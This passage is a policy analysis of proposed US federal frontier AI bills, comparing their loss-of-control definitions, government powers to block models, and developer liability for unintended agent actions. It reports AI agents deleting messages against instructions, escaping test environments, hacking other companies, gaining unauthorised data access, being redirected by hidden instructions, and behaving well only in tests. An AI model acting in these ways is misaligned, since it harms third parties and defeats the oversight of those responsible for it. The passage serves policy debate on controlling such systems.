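No federal law on frontier AI is in force, but members of Congress have proposed several. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the broadest definition of loss of control. It covers a system that acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, works outside its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or behaves unpredictably in ways that harm humanity. On the most natural reading, only the last of these requires harm.

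The misread request that emptied the mailbox would then be a loss-of-control scenario, because the agent deleted messages its user had told it to keep. If agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and departed from their instructions in 1 of every 1,000, the definition would produce 10,000 scenarios a day, and the few that deserved attention would be hard to find. California would count too few, because it excludes any scenario without a death or injury. A threshold between the two would probably be better, such as the "significant uninstructed actions" in the October guidance.

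The break-ins of 2026 gave legislators a more concrete reason to act. In July, after the hack by OpenAI's agents, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as the core of an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

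According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm, and its definition of catastrophic risk had no "single incident" rule. The draft would therefore have covered more near misses than the state laws. But it left out deception of the developer, the one category in the state laws that is mainly about misalignment.

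*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December 2026. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE the only bipartisan proposal of the three.

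| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
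| Effect on stronger state laws | They remain in force | They remain in force | They remain in force |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The main difference from the state laws is that the government could block a model, whereas California and New York mostly require developers to explain their practices. The government could use this power whether the danger came from misuse, misalignment or error, but only if somebody recognised the danger in time. Models that behave well only in tests are therefore a problem for these bills too.

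The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before internal and external use. Testing before internal use matters because a developer's own staff may give a model access to code and computers long before any customer does. Evaluators who work inside a company could also compare test results with the model's everyday behaviour, if the final law lets them see it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, although the MONITOR Act relies on outside organisations for its evaluations.

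SAFE would also allow the government to limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or the resources used to develop it, and to require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that officials could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. Such limits address loss of control earlier than incident reports can, by keeping people involved while a developer builds the next model.

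### Liability for what nobody intended

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Few other proposals tie liability so directly to the cause of an incident.

If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into an unrelated company, the company has no contract with the developer and may struggle to prove that anyone was careless. Under SAFE, the company could focus on what the agent did and whether anyone intended it. It wouldn't need to show whether a reasoning error or a misaligned goal caused the break-in, because both would qualify.

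The difficult cases depend on whose intention counts. A criminal who tells an agent to attack a hospital intends the attack, but the developer doesn't. When a stranger's hidden instruction redirects an office agent, neither the developer nor the user intends the result. If only the developer's intention matters, the rule could make developers pay for almost all misuse and hijacking. If the intention of whoever directed the agent also matters, the rule would cover mainly malfunctions and misalignment. The second reading fits the idea of an unintended action better, but the final text should say which one applies.

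A developer could fairly object that it doesn't control how other companies use its model. A start-up might give an agent the passwords to a payment system and no spending limit, and the developer would pay for a loss that the start-up could easily have prevented. One answer would be to let the developer recover some of the money from the start-up. The company with the empty mailbox would gain nothing either way, because it is a customer and not a third party.

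Losses could still exceed the developer's assets under the rule, which is one reason to combine it with powers that apply before harm occurs. Trahan has proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Timing may be SAFE's greatest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. The White House has moved faster on safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors.

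### The objection that the harms are speculative

Some critics think laws like these target the wrong harms. No AI agent is known to have killed 50 people by escaping its developer's control, but biased hiring software already keeps people out of jobs, and criminals already use AI to defraud people. Legislators have limited time and few officials know how to evaluate a model, so these critics argue that work on imagined catastrophes takes time away from helping people who need it now.

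Events in the EU give some support to the objection that work on frontier models takes effort away from present harms. The Commission can already enforce its rules for the largest models, while the strict rules for AI in hiring and credit won't apply until December 2027. However, the EU postponed the hiring and credit rules for practical reasons, so the delay isn't good evidence for the objection.

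*Trust but Verify* replies that risks that were hypothetical when California passed SB 53 are now documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Rep. Sara Jacobs makes a similar argument in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), citing models that break out of test environments and hack other companies.

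This reply refutes the claim that models never act outside their instructions in harmful ways. It is weaker as evidence of catastrophe, because reading several hundred rows of a company's data is far less harmful than killing more than 50 people. The case for preparing still depends partly on a forecast that capabilities will keep growing and that developers won't fix the underlying behaviour in time. Waiting for proof of that forecast could mean waiting until a catastrophe happens, and SB 53's planning and reporting duties are a small burden by comparison.

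The critics' argument about the thresholds is stronger. A law that covers only the largest harms does little for a business whose database an agent deletes, or for a company whose systems an agent breaks into when a test gets out of control. Requiring developers to report these smaller incidents would protect people from harm that is already happening and give governments better evidence about whether the larger dangers are real.
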